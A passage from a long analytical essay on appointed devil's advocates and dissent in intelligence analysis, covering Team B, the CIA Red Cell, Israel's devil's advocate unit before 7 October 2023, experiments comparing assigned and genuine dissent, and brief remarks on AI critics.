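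The committee blamed the services too, for sending relatively junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate opponents and for supervising the panel loosely. The exercise also cast the government's analysts as doves, although they held a wide range of views. In a separate statement, Senator Gary Hart pointed out that the Defense Department had more people on Team A than either the CIA or the State Department. Hart thought the competition was little more than camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker, and that it had stifled more balanced views.

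Hart's conclusion goes further than the committee's. The committee called the idea of outside review legitimate, accepted some of the panel's technical criticisms, and rejected a newspaper claim that Team B had completely reversed the estimate. It did not try to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the analytical faults the panel identified, such as rivalry between agencies and a habit of viewing each weapons programme in isolation, still damage American assessments. A panel whose members were badly chosen can still make sound criticisms, so readers have to check each one.

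The quiet panels differed from the notorious one in their leaders, members and publicity as well as their subjects, so the three cases are not enough to establish that outside critics do well on technical questions and badly on political ones. They offer a clearer lesson about how critics are selected. The members of the Pipes panel appear to have dissented sincerely, and their opinions were independent of Team A's, but not of the sponsor's. If a sponsor recruits experts with known views, their disagreement with the estimate is not evidence against it.

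Bush was angry about the leak, and the episode damaged the reputation of organised competition among analysts. Heuer complained that the services still taught a useful form of debate under the name "Team A/Team B", which he associated with "entrenched warfare between long-term adversaries".

### The Red Cell and the legal mandates

The next major push to appoint dissenters followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Two days later George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, ordered the CIA's head of analysis to set up a "red cell" that would think unconventionally about the full range of subjects. The cell was in place within days. The Defense Intelligence Agency also appointed a devil's advocate.

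Unlike the advocate that Wilson had described, who argued against a draft estimate, the Red Cell's members wrote their own memos, "intended to provoke thought rather than to provide authoritative assessment". Memo number 107, dated a week before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, discussed the possibility that Saddam Hussein would go into exile. Its number suggests that the unit produced about six memos a month. Writers who only have to provoke thought can explore possibilities that a cautious estimate would leave out. However, it is hard to say when such a memo has failed, so it is hard to tell whether the unit improves anyone's judgement.

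Robert Ovelmen, the unit's co-chief from the immediate aftermath of the attacks until he retired, had joined the CIA in 1980 and had led its working group on Germany after the Berlin Wall fell. An insider of his standing could probably get a hearing more easily than the bright young case officer Shryock had in mind. Ovelmen co-wrote *Navigating a More Uncertain World* (2026), an article in The Cipher Brief on the Red Cell's lessons.

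Marchio regards the Red Cell as a success and notes that, like the most widely accepted proposals of 1974, it was small, stood outside the main analytic offices and worked selectively. But the division had warned in 1974 that the most acceptable options were generally the least likely to have an effect. The Red Cell was about a year old when the services wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. It may never have examined that judgement, but the example shows that a service can have a unit for unconventional thinking and still hold a conventional view that is badly wrong.

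The intelligence failures over the 2001 attacks and Iraq's weapons turned assigned dissent from an experiment into an official requirement. The 9/11 Commission wanted the government to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee all the services, and provided for the Director to conduct alternative analysis of the conclusions in their reports. The Act also used the common name for this, "red team analysis".

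In 2005 the commission on the Iraq failure went further and called for a formal system of competitive and even explicitly contrarian analysis, by groups "licensed to be troublesome". It had also studied Team B, and said that contrarians should not just take a harder line than the official view. A 1986 paper from the CIA's Near East office was contrarian in the other direction. It argued that an Iranian victory over Iraq could make Iran more moderate and reduce the threat to its neighbours, while most observers thought that victory would encourage Iran to export its revolution.

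In 2007, the new director's office put the law's general language into practice through Intelligence Community Directive 203, which set standards for analysis. Its fourth standard required alternative analysis where appropriate. It also said analysts should use insights from structured techniques "to the extent possible". Evaluators then scored finished papers against the standards, which gave analysts a reason to add a technique to a paper whether or not it had helped them.

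A 2015 revision deleted the language on structured techniques from the fourth standard. Marchio, who led the revision, says one reason was to remove this incentive to "check the box". Readers learn little from an alternative that every paper must contain, just as they learn little from an objection by a critic who has to object to every draft.

A mandate is also weak evidence of what analysts actually do. Heuer said in 2009 that structured techniques were the exception even at the National Intelligence Council. According to Marchio, RAND researchers reported in 2016 that analysts were using the techniques much more, but that most agencies did not systematically track how often analysts used them or how they affected quality. Officials have nevertheless continued to call for appointed dissenters after failures. In 2023 John Durham, the special counsel who examined the FBI's investigation of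 the 2016 Trump campaign, recommended that the Justice Department consider appointing an official to challenge politically sensitive surveillance applications.

### Israel's devil's advocate unit and 7 October 2023

After the 1973 war, Israel created a permanent devil's advocate, something the United States had only discussed. Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*, explains that Israel's military intelligence service, Aman, takes the lead in advising the government on strategic questions, including the risk of war. Unlike the United States and Britain, Israel has no committee or director to combine the judgements of its services.

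The Agranat Commission, which investigated the 1973 failure, thought Aman's dominance was one of the main causes. It wanted rival sources of analysis, so it recommended an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research unit at the Foreign Ministry and an analytic unit in Mossad, the foreign intelligence service. Aman would confine itself to military matters. A commission in 1963 had made similar proposals. Mossad got its unit and the Foreign Ministry's research improved for a while, but most of the plan lapsed. Roll blames institutional inertia, opposition from Aman and politicians' lack of interest.

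The devil's advocate unit was a smaller change, because it added a critic inside Aman without reducing Aman's leading role. Its name, *Ipcha Mistabra*, is an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite is more likely". The unit questions the military's assessments and the assumptions behind them. Its head can send papers to senior commanders and political leaders, and argue the contrary case in Aman's meetings in front of the head of military intelligence. By 1985 the unit was well enough regarded that the CIA's professional journal reprinted an Israeli article on how it worked.

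By the autumn of 2023, Aman had believed for years that Israel's military power deterred Hamas, the group that ruled Gaza, and that its leader there, Yahya Sinwar, wanted quiet. The head of the devil's advocate unit disagreed. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, the officer challenged this view four times in one week:

| Date in 2023 | How the officer gave the warning |
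|---|---|
| 21 September | A written note, distributed widely to military and political decision-makers |
| 26 September | A second written note, with the same distribution |
| 26 September | A speech at the intelligence branch's annual strategic assessment |
| 27 September | An argument at a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence |

The officer's central claim was that Hamas would soon start a confrontation with Israel. The officer argued that Hamas saw its strategic position worsening as Israel and Saudi Arabia moved towards normal relations and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, showed signs of recovery. Hamas attacked ten days after the last of these warnings.

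This account comes from a leaked letter, quoted by Israel's Channel 12, that the officer wrote on 3 December 2023. That was two months after the attack, when anyone in military intelligence would have wanted to show that they had seen it coming. The letter is easier to believe because it gives specific dates and because the notes were widely distributed, so many recipients could have contradicted a false claim. But it is still a summary by someone who had a stake in how the events were judged and knew what had happened next.

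In the quoted passages, the officer did not say when, where or how Hamas would act. "Confrontation" could have meant rocket fire or a few days of border clashes, which Israel had experienced many times. The passages do not mention thousands of fighters crossing the border to attack towns and army bases. A commander who accepted the warning would still have had to guess whether to prepare for rockets, move troops to the border or cancel leave.

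The passages also rely on strategic reasoning and contain no new report from Gaza. Because the officer's job was to disagree, the recipients needed evidence they could check, like the field hospitals in the Marovian example, but the argument contained little.

More specific warnings also failed. In May 2023 the intelligence officer of Israel's southern command complained that Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, was devoting too little effort to Gaza. The remedy was obvious, but the gaps remained. The military had given priority to Lebanon and Iran for years because it mistakenly thought Gaza was under control, so it collected less of the evidence that might have corrected that judgement.

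The military published part of its own inquiry in February 2025. According to Roll, the inquiry found that the belief in deterrence had prevented intelligence officers from interpreting the signs of an attack that Hamas had been planning for years. Contradictory information was available even in the last few hours before the attack, but officers did not use it to question their assumptions or issue an immediate warning. Shin Bet, the domestic security service, admitted in March 2025 that it had also largely failed to read the signals.

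Roll separates the long misreading of Hamas from the failure to give warning on the final night. The September papers addressed the misreading. If commanders had taken them seriously, they might have read the signs on the night of 6 October with more suspicion. But a devil's advocate unit, which writes papers and argues in weekly meetings, has little part in decisions officers make by telephone at three in the morning.

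Roll argues that the mistaken view of Hamas came to a considerable extent from Israel's political leaders, who had built their Palestinian policy on it. So a critic inside Aman was disputing a belief that Aman shared with the leaders it served. Several people dissented before the attack, but more authoritative figures decisively rejected their views.

No published finding shows which of these reasons explains why the four warnings changed nothing, and several may have contributed. It may also have been sensible to ignore the unit most of the time. Nobody outside the military knows how often it had predicted a war that did not come. Its September 2023 warning deserved little weight if it had done so every year, because false warnings of rare events accumulate quickly, but the recipients made a much worse mistake if the unit had rarely predicted war and was often right.

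Israelis disagree about the remedy. Hanan Shai, a reserve colonel, argues that Israel should rely less on warning and more on being able to defeat an enemy that attacks by surprise. Roll thinks it is too early to give up on strategic intelligence and wants a new inquiry to re-examine Aman's dominance. Marchio concludes from this history that a service should not depend on a single office or person to supply alternatives. But Israel collected too little intelligence in Gaza, and several units reading the same reports could all have missed the attack.

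### Routine use and missing records

Services created most of these critics after one disaster and remember them mainly because of another. A less dramatic example is the Dutch military intelligence service, which has employed a devil's advocate for quality assurance since 2008. An advocate who reviews routine papers will mostly see judgements that turn out to be right, so a post like this could show how often an advocate objects to sound work, which the famous cases cannot show.

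Historians can't work out how much a critic's objections were worth, because they see far more cases where the judgement under review was wrong than cases where it was right. When a critic objects to a wrong judgement, the objection may be remembered as an ignored warning, like the one in September 2023. When a critic misses an error, a later inquiry may examine why. But when a critic lets a right judgement pass, there is nothing to remember, and when a critic objects to one, people forget the objection or remember it as a nuisance.

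Successes are also hard to see. If a devil's advocate notices that three reports come from one newspaper, and the analyst corrects the draft before anyone else sees it, the finished paper will be better but won't show that the advocate helped. Marchio spent 11 years evaluating American intelligence papers and often could not tell whether the analysts had used a structured technique. Some told him they had used one but left it out to make the paper easier to read. If a warning leads a government to reinforce a border and the enemy then calls off its attack, the warning may look like a false alarm.

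The cases still show that managers prefer weak critics, that a sponsor can choose critics to suit a conclusion, and that an official dissenter can reach every important reader without changing the policy. They don't show how common these failures are or whether judgements would have been worse without a critic. To find out, a service would have to record its judgement before and after each challenge, the objection, and what eventually happened. It would also need the same records for similar papers that no advocate had reviewed. Preferably, it would choose by lot which papers to review, because if managers send advocates the hardest papers, the advocates will look worse than they are.

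## Experiments comparing assigned and genuine dissent

Unlike intelligence records, experiments can compare groups with and without an appointed devil's advocate on a problem whose best answer the researchers already know. Management researchers have mostly compared an appointed critic with no critic, and found that the critic helps. Psychologists have compared an appointed critic with someone who sincerely disagrees, and found that the appointed critic helps less. These findings are compatible because an appointed critic can be less useful than a sincere one and still be better than none.

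### Appointed critics compared with no critic

Most of the management experiments compare devil's advocacy with two other ways of making a group decision. In a consensus group, members discuss the problem until they agree. In dialectical inquiry, someone attacks a proposed plan and proposes a rival one, and the group debates both.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus in a laboratory experiment in 1986. Groups using either of the first two methods made better recommendations, based on better assumptions, than the consensus groups, but their members were less satisfied. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) reports a similar comparison with middle managers whose careers were advancing quickly. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry again led to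 significantly better decisions than consensus, and neither did better than the other. Members of those groups reported reconsidering their own assumptions more than members of the consensus groups, but they accepted their group's decision less readily. All three kinds of group became better and faster with practice.

One reason may be that criticism brings out what members already know. In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989), groups that used either conflict method produced better recommendations and assumptions than their average member did. They also made better use of their members' abilities than consensus groups did.

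Later reviews mostly agree that appointed critics help. Charles Schwenk pooled the early experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis, which psychologists still cite as evidence that these techniques improve decisions. In *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, Fjermestad (2019) reviewed 52 studies spanning fifty years. The experiments, which mostly used students, favoured devil's advocacy, while case and field studies of working managers supported dialectical inquiry. The results also depended on whether people took part in the debate or only received someone else's criticism.

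People who only receive a critique are in much the same position as someone who reads an AI critic's objections. In Schwenk (1984), *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, participants worked on a company's strategy after reading the critique or watching it on videotape, so they could not question the critic. In early experiments of this kind, a written critique helped individuals make better decisions, according to Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*.

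The results vary with the task and the people. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) describes two experiments with a business game, one with students and one with experienced managers, in which dialectical inquiry left companies in a better long-term position than either devil's advocacy or consensus. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (1994), Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry but took longer. With a devil's advocate, groups whose members scored low on cognitive complexity (roughly, the ability to see an issue from several sides) made poorer recommendations than the other groups and participated less equally.

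The favourable results are less conclusive than they look, for two reasons. First, consensus is a fairly weak baseline. Fjermestad notes that groups seeking agreement without a set procedure often do worse than groups that follow one. Second, devil's advocacy gives a group a procedure as well as a critic. Writing down a plan's assumptions so that someone can attack them may by itself improve the plan.

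The other problem is that researchers can judge whether a plan for a business case is well argued, but they cannot show that the company would have prospered by following it. A plan that has been through criticism will probably anticipate more objections, so judges may score it higher even if it would work no better.

### Nemeth's experiments with believers and role-players

Like some of the American intelligence managers in 1974, the Berkeley psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that a role-player could replace a sincere dissenter. She tested this in two experiments, published in 2001, that used identical arguments and changed only what people knew about the person making them.

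Nemeth describes both experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions*. In one, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in an injury case, choosing among eight bands from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". The researchers knew from earlier tests that people would choose a low figure, and every participant chose one below $150,000.

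Each participant then read what the other three had supposedly written, all of which the researchers had programmed in advance. Two of the three agreed with the participant. The third also agreed in some groups, but argued for high compensation in others. Some participants understood that this was the dissenter's own opinion. Others read the same arguments but knew that the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate.

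Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted them, separated original ideas from paraphrases of the reading, and noted which side each supported. People who had faced the sincere dissenter generally had the most original ideas, and these covered both sides fairly evenly. People who had faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts in favour of the position they already held. Psychologists call this bolstering, and it is close to the opposite of what a manager wants from appointing an advocate.

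Nemeth concludes that the devil's advocate stimulated people to defend their original view, but this conclusion rests on a comparison with sincere dissent. People defended their view more with an advocate than with a sincere dissenter, but they might have defended it just as much with no dissenter at all. To conclude that an advocate makes thinking worse, we would need to know that people with an advocate thought more one-sidedly than people whose group was unanimous.

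The task also had no correct answer, so the experiment measured how people thought but could not show whether they judged well. Balanced thinking does not always improve judgment. If $100,000 was a fair award, someone who thought of five more reasons for it was no less accurate than someone who thought of reasons on both sides.

The other experiment, which Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether an advocate does better when people know what the advocate really thinks. Groups of four discussed a management problem on screen for eight rounds. One member worked for the researchers and typed objections from a script. The script never changed, but the participants received one of four descriptions of the dissenter:

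- a person giving their own opinion, whom nobody had asked to play a role
- a devil's advocate whose real opinion was unknown
- a devil's advocate who was known to agree with the majority
- a devil's advocate who was known to believe the objections

The participants then listed as many solutions to the problem as they could. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter produced more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who had faced any of the advocates. Results did not differ significantly among the three kinds of advocate.

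Asking someone to play devil's advocate seems to have removed the benefit of dissent, surprisingly even when the advocate believed the objections. This advocate held the same opinion as the sincere dissenter and used the same words, and everyone knew the advocate held that opinion. The only difference was the experimenter's request. If that request was enough to remove the benefit, an organisation cannot fix the problem just by choosing an advocate who agrees with the brief.

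An organization may still be able to ask a sincere critic to speak. Nemeth points out that after the Catholic Church abolished the traditional devil's advocate in 1983, it invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had already publicly called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against making her a saint. The Church decided that his argument was irrelevant, although Nemeth suspects that it led to better scrutiny of the evidence. Like the advocate in the experiment, Hitchens believed what he was asked to argue, but the Church had invited him to give his own view rather than play a part. Nemeth's experiments did not test whether this difference matters.

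Counting solutions also doesn't show whether any of them would work. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) makes this point about research on dissent in general, noting that more creative solutions are not necessarily better ones. An intelligence analyst who thinks of nine explanations for a troop movement is more likely to include the right one than an analyst who thinks of three, but still has to choose among them.

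### Groups whose members already disagree

Nemeth's scripted dissenters could not react to anything the participants wrote. A group of German psychologists instead studied people who talked face to face. They first asked people individually for their opinions, then formed some groups whose members agreed and others whose members disagreed. They also appointed a devil's advocate in some groups of each kind, which let them compare assigned and genuine dissent in a single experiment.

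*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) used this design with 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations, in groups of three. Each group had to make a decision and could choose further information to read. Groups often choose material that supports the option they already prefer, a habit that structured techniques in intelligence analysis are meant to break.

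Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. The advocate may still have helped, since later papers by the same research group cite the experiment as one in which such techniques improved group decision-making. The participants were working adults, and the experiment came from a different laboratory than Nemeth's, so the advantage of genuine dissent does not depend on one team's methods.

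Lower confidence was an important reason that disagreement changed what people chose to read. People who discover that a colleague has reached a different conclusion have a reason to doubt their own, and that doubt gives them more reason to read something that might prove them wrong. An appointed advocate gives them no such reason for doubt, because everyone knows the advocate would have objected anyway.

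Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, applied the same design to losing investments. Three-person groups repeatedly decided how to divide money between two alternatives. People often maintain or increase their investment in an alternative after it starts to lose money. This tendency was weaker in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

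This result suggests that managers may not have to choose between the two kinds of dissent. A devil's advocate may make it easier for a real dissenter to speak by making criticism a normal part of the meeting. It may also stop the majority from settling the matter quickly. The experiment did not establish which of these happened. A smaller commitment is also not necessarily a better decision, since some losing investments recover.

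### Correct answers in hidden-profile tasks

Hidden-profile tasks, like the one about the smuggler's ship, allow a stricter test because they have a right answer. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues used one to study genuine dissent. Groups of three students had to choose one of four candidates for an airline pilot job. The best candidate had seven good attributes and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad.

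Each student saw only six attributes per candidate. The researchers had divided the information so that the best candidate appeared to have three good points and three bad ones, while each rival appeared to have four good and two bad. In a trial with full information, 87 per cent of 71 students picked the best candidate. In another trial, 83 students saw only one member's share, and 11 per cent picked the best candidate.

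In the main experiment, the researchers asked each student for a preference before forming the groups. This let them separate two possible benefits of dissent. A dissenter might help by being right, or by making everyone discuss the question more thoroughly, even if the dissenter is wrong. The table gives the results for the 135 groups they analysed.

| Opinions before the discussion | Groups | Groups that chose the best candidate |
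|---|---|---|
| All three favoured the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| Every member had full information | 19 | 19 (100%) |

Dissent helped even when every member was wrong at the start. Groups with some disagreement talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71 per cent of the available facts, while groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54 per cent. One group that agreed mentioned no facts. Its members told each other whom they preferred, found that they had all chosen the same person, and ended the discussion.

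Dissent helped in other ways besides prolonging discussion. Groups in which one member was right mentioned 77 per cent of the facts about the best candidate, compared with 58 per cent in groups where members disagreed and all were wrong, although they did not talk for longer than other groups that disagreed or mention significantly more facts overall. The member who was right had no more information than the others and could not have proved the case alone. That person helped mainly by keeping the best candidate under discussion until the others had contributed what they knew.

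The benefit of a dissenter who is right is well supported, but the benefit of one who is wrong is less certain. The difference between 7 and 26 per cent would no longer be statistically significant if one more of the 28 groups that agreed had chosen the best candidate, which would have raised the 7 per cent to 11. Garold Stasser and William Titus, who invented the task in 1985, found no benefit in an earlier experiment. In their conflict condition, 12 per cent of groups found the answer, compared with 24 per cent in the consensus condition. But they tried to create disagreement by giving people different facts, and this produced the intended pattern of opinions in at most 15 of 57 groups.

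Dissent from someone who is wrong may help as much as the table suggests, but about three-quarters of the groups with such dissent still chose badly. The students also had an advantage over intelligence analysts, because the researchers had told them that one candidate was clearly the best and that each of them had some unique information.

Two other experiments used hidden-profile tasks to test assigned dissent. Greitemeyer and colleagues had groups of three choose among three options and told each member to argue for one of them, whatever the member really thought. The members swapped roles during the discussion so that nobody became too attached to one option and anyone who knew a fact against an option would at some point have a reason to mention it. Each group did four tasks in a row.

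Groups with assigned advocates mentioned more facts than groups that talked freely, and over four tasks they shared more and more of the facts that only one member knew. However, their decisions did not improve significantly. Someone was always assigned to argue for the right option, which suggests that having its case stated is not enough. People may also have to take that case seriously when they choose.

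*Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) reports the more favourable experiment, in which groups worked on a murder mystery and their members had different clues. In some groups, one member was told to act as devil's advocate by questioning assumptions, probing lines of thinking and encouraging the others to think differently (Roberto, 2012, *Devil's Advocates*). Groups with an advocate did much better than groups without one.

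This is good evidence that an appointed critic can make a group more accurate. As Greitemeyer and colleagues had pointed out, most of the evidence before 2013 that devil's advocacy improves decisions came from tasks in which everyone had the same information. The benefit in those tasks might have come entirely from each person thinking harder about facts they already had. In the murder mystery, group members had to get facts from each other.

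The researchers did not observe the advocates during the discussion, so how they achieved this is less clear. They may have made strong arguments against the favoured suspect, or may just have asked questions until someone mentioned a missing clue. Waddell and colleagues think the benefit may be smaller when the answer is better hidden, and they recommend devil's advocacy only for teams already used to constructive criticism. An intelligence service, however, is likely to want an advocate most when a team is not used to criticism and the truth is well hidden.

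Both experiments are consistent with the wider research on these tasks. Nicholson et al. cite a meta-analysis of 25 years of hidden-profile studies, which found a correlation of 0.56 between the share of members' unique information that a group pooled and the quality of its decision. That correlation is strong, but a group can still share a great deal and choose badly.

### Why the findings seem to conflict

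The experiments appear to disagree mainly because they compare different things and measure different results.

| Experiment | What it compared | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schweiger and colleagues | Assigned dissent and consensus | Quality of decisions on strategy | Assigned dissent did better |
| Nemeth's compensation case | Assigned and genuine dissent | Thoughts | Genuine dissent led to more balanced thinking |
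| Nemeth and colleagues | Three kinds of assigned dissent and genuine dissent | Solutions | Genuine dissent did better than all three |
| Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey | Assigned and genuine dissent | Choice of information | Genuine dissent reduced bias more |
| Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey | Assigned and genuine dissent | Commitment to a losing choice | Commitment fell in groups with both |
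| Schulz-Hardt and colleagues | Genuine dissent and agreement | Correct answers | Genuine dissent did better |
| Waddell and colleagues | Assigned dissent and no assigned role | Success on a murder mystery | Assigned dissent did better |

None of these experiments compares assigned and genuine dissent by how often people reach the right answer. Two measure success on a problem with a known solution, but one tests only genuine dissent and the other only assigned dissent. They also use different problems, so comparing their results would not show which kind of dissent helps more. The claim that genuine dissent is superior rests on what people thought, wrote and chose to read.

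How far we can generalise from Nemeth's findings depends partly on whether people who think about both sides and read opposing evidence are right more often. It is reasonable to expect that they are, and the hidden-profile results give this some support. But the groups whose members argued for assigned options became better at sharing facts without making significantly better decisions.

Managers also seldom have a choice between an advocate and a sincere dissenter, because they can appoint an advocate within minutes but cannot create a sincere dissenter in a team that agrees. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that organisations can build disagreement into a group only if they know people's opinions in advance and are free to choose the members. For a team whose members are already fixed and agree, the studies that compare an advocate with no advocate are more relevant, and their results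 mostly favour having an advocate.

### Why role-playing may fail, and what applies to machines

Researchers have suggested several reasons why an appointed critic has less effect than someone who sincerely disagrees, and the simplest is lack of effort. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, an extract from a book on group decisions, argues that devil's advocates have little to gain by pressing their case, so they often let the majority win. This may well happen in real meetings, and in experiments where an ordinary group member plays the devil's advocate. It cannot explain Nemeth's results, because her advocates and sincere dissenters used the same script.

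Another suggested explanation is that listeners think the advocate is insincere. Their reaction is partly reasonable, because an advocate's decision to object is not in itself evidence of a mistake. But the experiment with three kinds of advocate suggests that insincerity is not the whole explanation. Participants who knew that the advocate believed the objections had as much reason to reconsider as those who heard the sincere dissenter, yet they produced fewer solutions.

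In an interview for Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth also says that people can't have a real argument with someone who is pretending. The advocate will not give in to a good reply, so there is little point in looking for one. This fits the result for the advocate who believed the objections, since someone assigned a role has to keep playing it whatever they believe. But participants in these experiments had no real exchange with either kind of dissenter, because the messages were fixed in advance. At most, they could have been reacting to the exchange they expected. To test this explanation, researchers would have to compare advocates who are allowed to change their minds with advocates who are not.

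A devil's advocate may also make people feel that they have already considered the other side, so a team could return to its first view with more confidence after hearing a critique. Bolstering and the finding that confidence affects what groups choose to read both fit this explanation, but neither tests it directly. A direct test would ask people how thoroughly they thought they had examined the opposing case and compare their answers with how thoroughly they had actually done so.

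These explanations have different implications for an AI critic, which has no career or reputation at stake in the argument:

- *Lack of effort* is the least likely to carry over. A person may hold back to avoid annoying colleagues, but a program does not have to work with them afterwards. How hard it presses depends on its training and instructions.
- *Insincerity* applies strongly if people know that someone told the AI to object. Nemeth thinks that a dissenter's courage is part of what makes others wonder if they are wrong. An AI risks nothing by objecting, so its objection cannot show courage.
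- *The lack of a real exchange* applies only in part. A language model can answer a counterargument and withdraw a bad objection, which a fixed script can't do. But people may see little point in winning over a program that has no vote and would argue the other side if asked.
- *The feeling of having considered the other side* depends on the reader, so it could apply in full. If a critique takes seconds to produce, a team can get this feeling with very little work.

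These predictions come from experiments on people, and only experiments with AI advocates can show whether they hold. They also concern how people react to a critic, which is only part of what makes a critic useful. In the pilot experiment, a member who favoured the best candidate helped mainly by getting the group to talk about that candidate. An AI critic that named the right alternative might do the same even if nobody thought it was sincere, as long as the group discussed the alternative rather than just noting it.

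## Tests of structured techniques on intelligence problems, by analysts and by AI

Most participants in the experiments on dissent were students or business managers. Researchers have run far fewer tests on intelligence analysts, and most of those were of structured analytic techniques, which an analyst can often use without a critic. Although US law had provided for alternative analysis since 2004, Heuer said in 2009 that no part of the US intelligence services had the authority or resources to test these techniques systematically.

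### Papers that consider more outcomes

Artner, Girven and Bruce wrote *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016), a pilot review for RAND, an American research organisation. They read 63 finished papers and looked for signs that the analysts had used a structured technique.

| Papers | Number reviewed | Showed use of a technique |
|---|---|---|
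| CIA intelligence assessments, July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council products, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four issues, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

The reviewers then judged the papers by the official analytic standards, such as how well a paper describes its sources, expresses uncertainty and separates assumptions from judgements. Results were mixed but generally successful, whether or not a paper used a structured technique. Papers that used one did somewhat better on logic and on separating assumptions from judgements, and clearly better on considering alternatives. The others tended to predict a single outcome, usually that current trends would continue.

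Part of this advantage comes from how the techniques work. The most common one in the sample was alternative scenarios, in which analysts describe several possible futures, and a paper that does this will almost automatically do well on a standard that calls for alternatives. The reviewers also knew which papers showed the use of a technique when they judged quality, and analysts may have chosen to use a technique when the subject suited it.

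The reviewers deliberately left out accuracy. They would have needed to know the right answers to score it, and they noted that careless scoring can reward analysts for easy predictions. The review therefore can't show whether the techniques made analysts right more often. In the Marovian example, analysts might write that the ceasefire is very likely to hold and then describe four other futures, including a rogue attack by the northern corps. If the corps attacks, their readers will be better prepared than readers of a paper with the same forecast and no alternatives, but the two forecasts will have been equally accurate.

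Considering more outcomes can make forecasts worse. Artner and colleagues cite two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which people who developed scenarios made less accurate predictions. A plausible reason is that a detailed story about how something could happen makes it seem more likely. Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson replied that intelligence services use scenarios to outline possibilities, not to predict. That is a fair defence, but a service that accepts it cannot also claim that scenarios improve its forecasts.

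Analysts did not report using devil's advocacy or analysis of competing hypotheses in any of the technique papers in the sample, though they may have used either without saying so. One paper presented a Team A/Team B exercise. The reviewers wanted to know whether its two sides reflected a real disagreement among the analysts or just the method, but readers could not tell from the paper.

### A favourable review of devil's advocacy

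Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, evaluated 12 core techniques. He searched the research literature systematically, working from a random sample of more than 2,000 studies, and found moderate to strong evidence for three of the techniques: brainstorming, analysis of competing hypotheses and devil's advocacy. He also concluded that conflict tends to improve the quality of analysis.

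The RAND reviewers read the research on devil's advocacy less favourably. They cited academic work finding that it does not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes makes them more confident in their existing view. One source, an experiment by Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, compared devil's advocates with a sincere dissenter, which is a harder test than comparing them with no critic. The evidence from both kinds of comparison comes largely from people who are not intelligence analysts, so Coulthart's verdict gives intelligence services a reason to try devil's advocacy but is weaker evidence that it works for their analysts.

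Coulthart also surveyed 80 analysts at one American agency, and a third said they never used the techniques. Analysts who had been trained in the techniques or thought them valuable used them more. Time pressure had no statistically significant relation to use, although many of the people RAND interviewed said the techniques took too long.

He also found that weighing evidence appeared to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, and an experiment with 21 graduate students suggested the same. This is in some tension with his support for analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts are supposed to choose among hypotheses using only the evidence against each one.

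### Fifty analysts and four tribes

In the usual version of the method, analysts rate each piece of evidence from −2 (highly inconsistent with a hypothesis) to +2 (highly consistent), then add up only the negative scores. Suppose four of five reports strongly support one hypothesis and the fifth strongly contradicts it, while one report weakly supports a rival hypothesis and another weakly contradicts it. The first hypothesis scores −2 and the second −1, so the method ranks the second higher, although most of the evidence supports the first.

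Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the method on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, with an average of 14 months' experience. Half, chosen at random, received a half-day of training and were told to use the method on an intelligence problem. The other half worked on the same problem before any training and could approach it however they liked.

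The problem concerned a captive from a fictional region with four tribes. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about the captive, such as his languages and whether he had a job. For each fact, they also knew the percentage of each tribe it applied to. The researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate the correct probability that he belonged to each tribe, treating the 12 facts as independent.

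| Tribe | Share of the population | Correct probability for the captive |
|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

If we divide the population shares out of the correct probabilities, the 12 facts alone fit Acanda and Conda about equally well. Conda is the better answer because it is six times as large, so an analyst who ignored the shares had almost no way to choose between the two.

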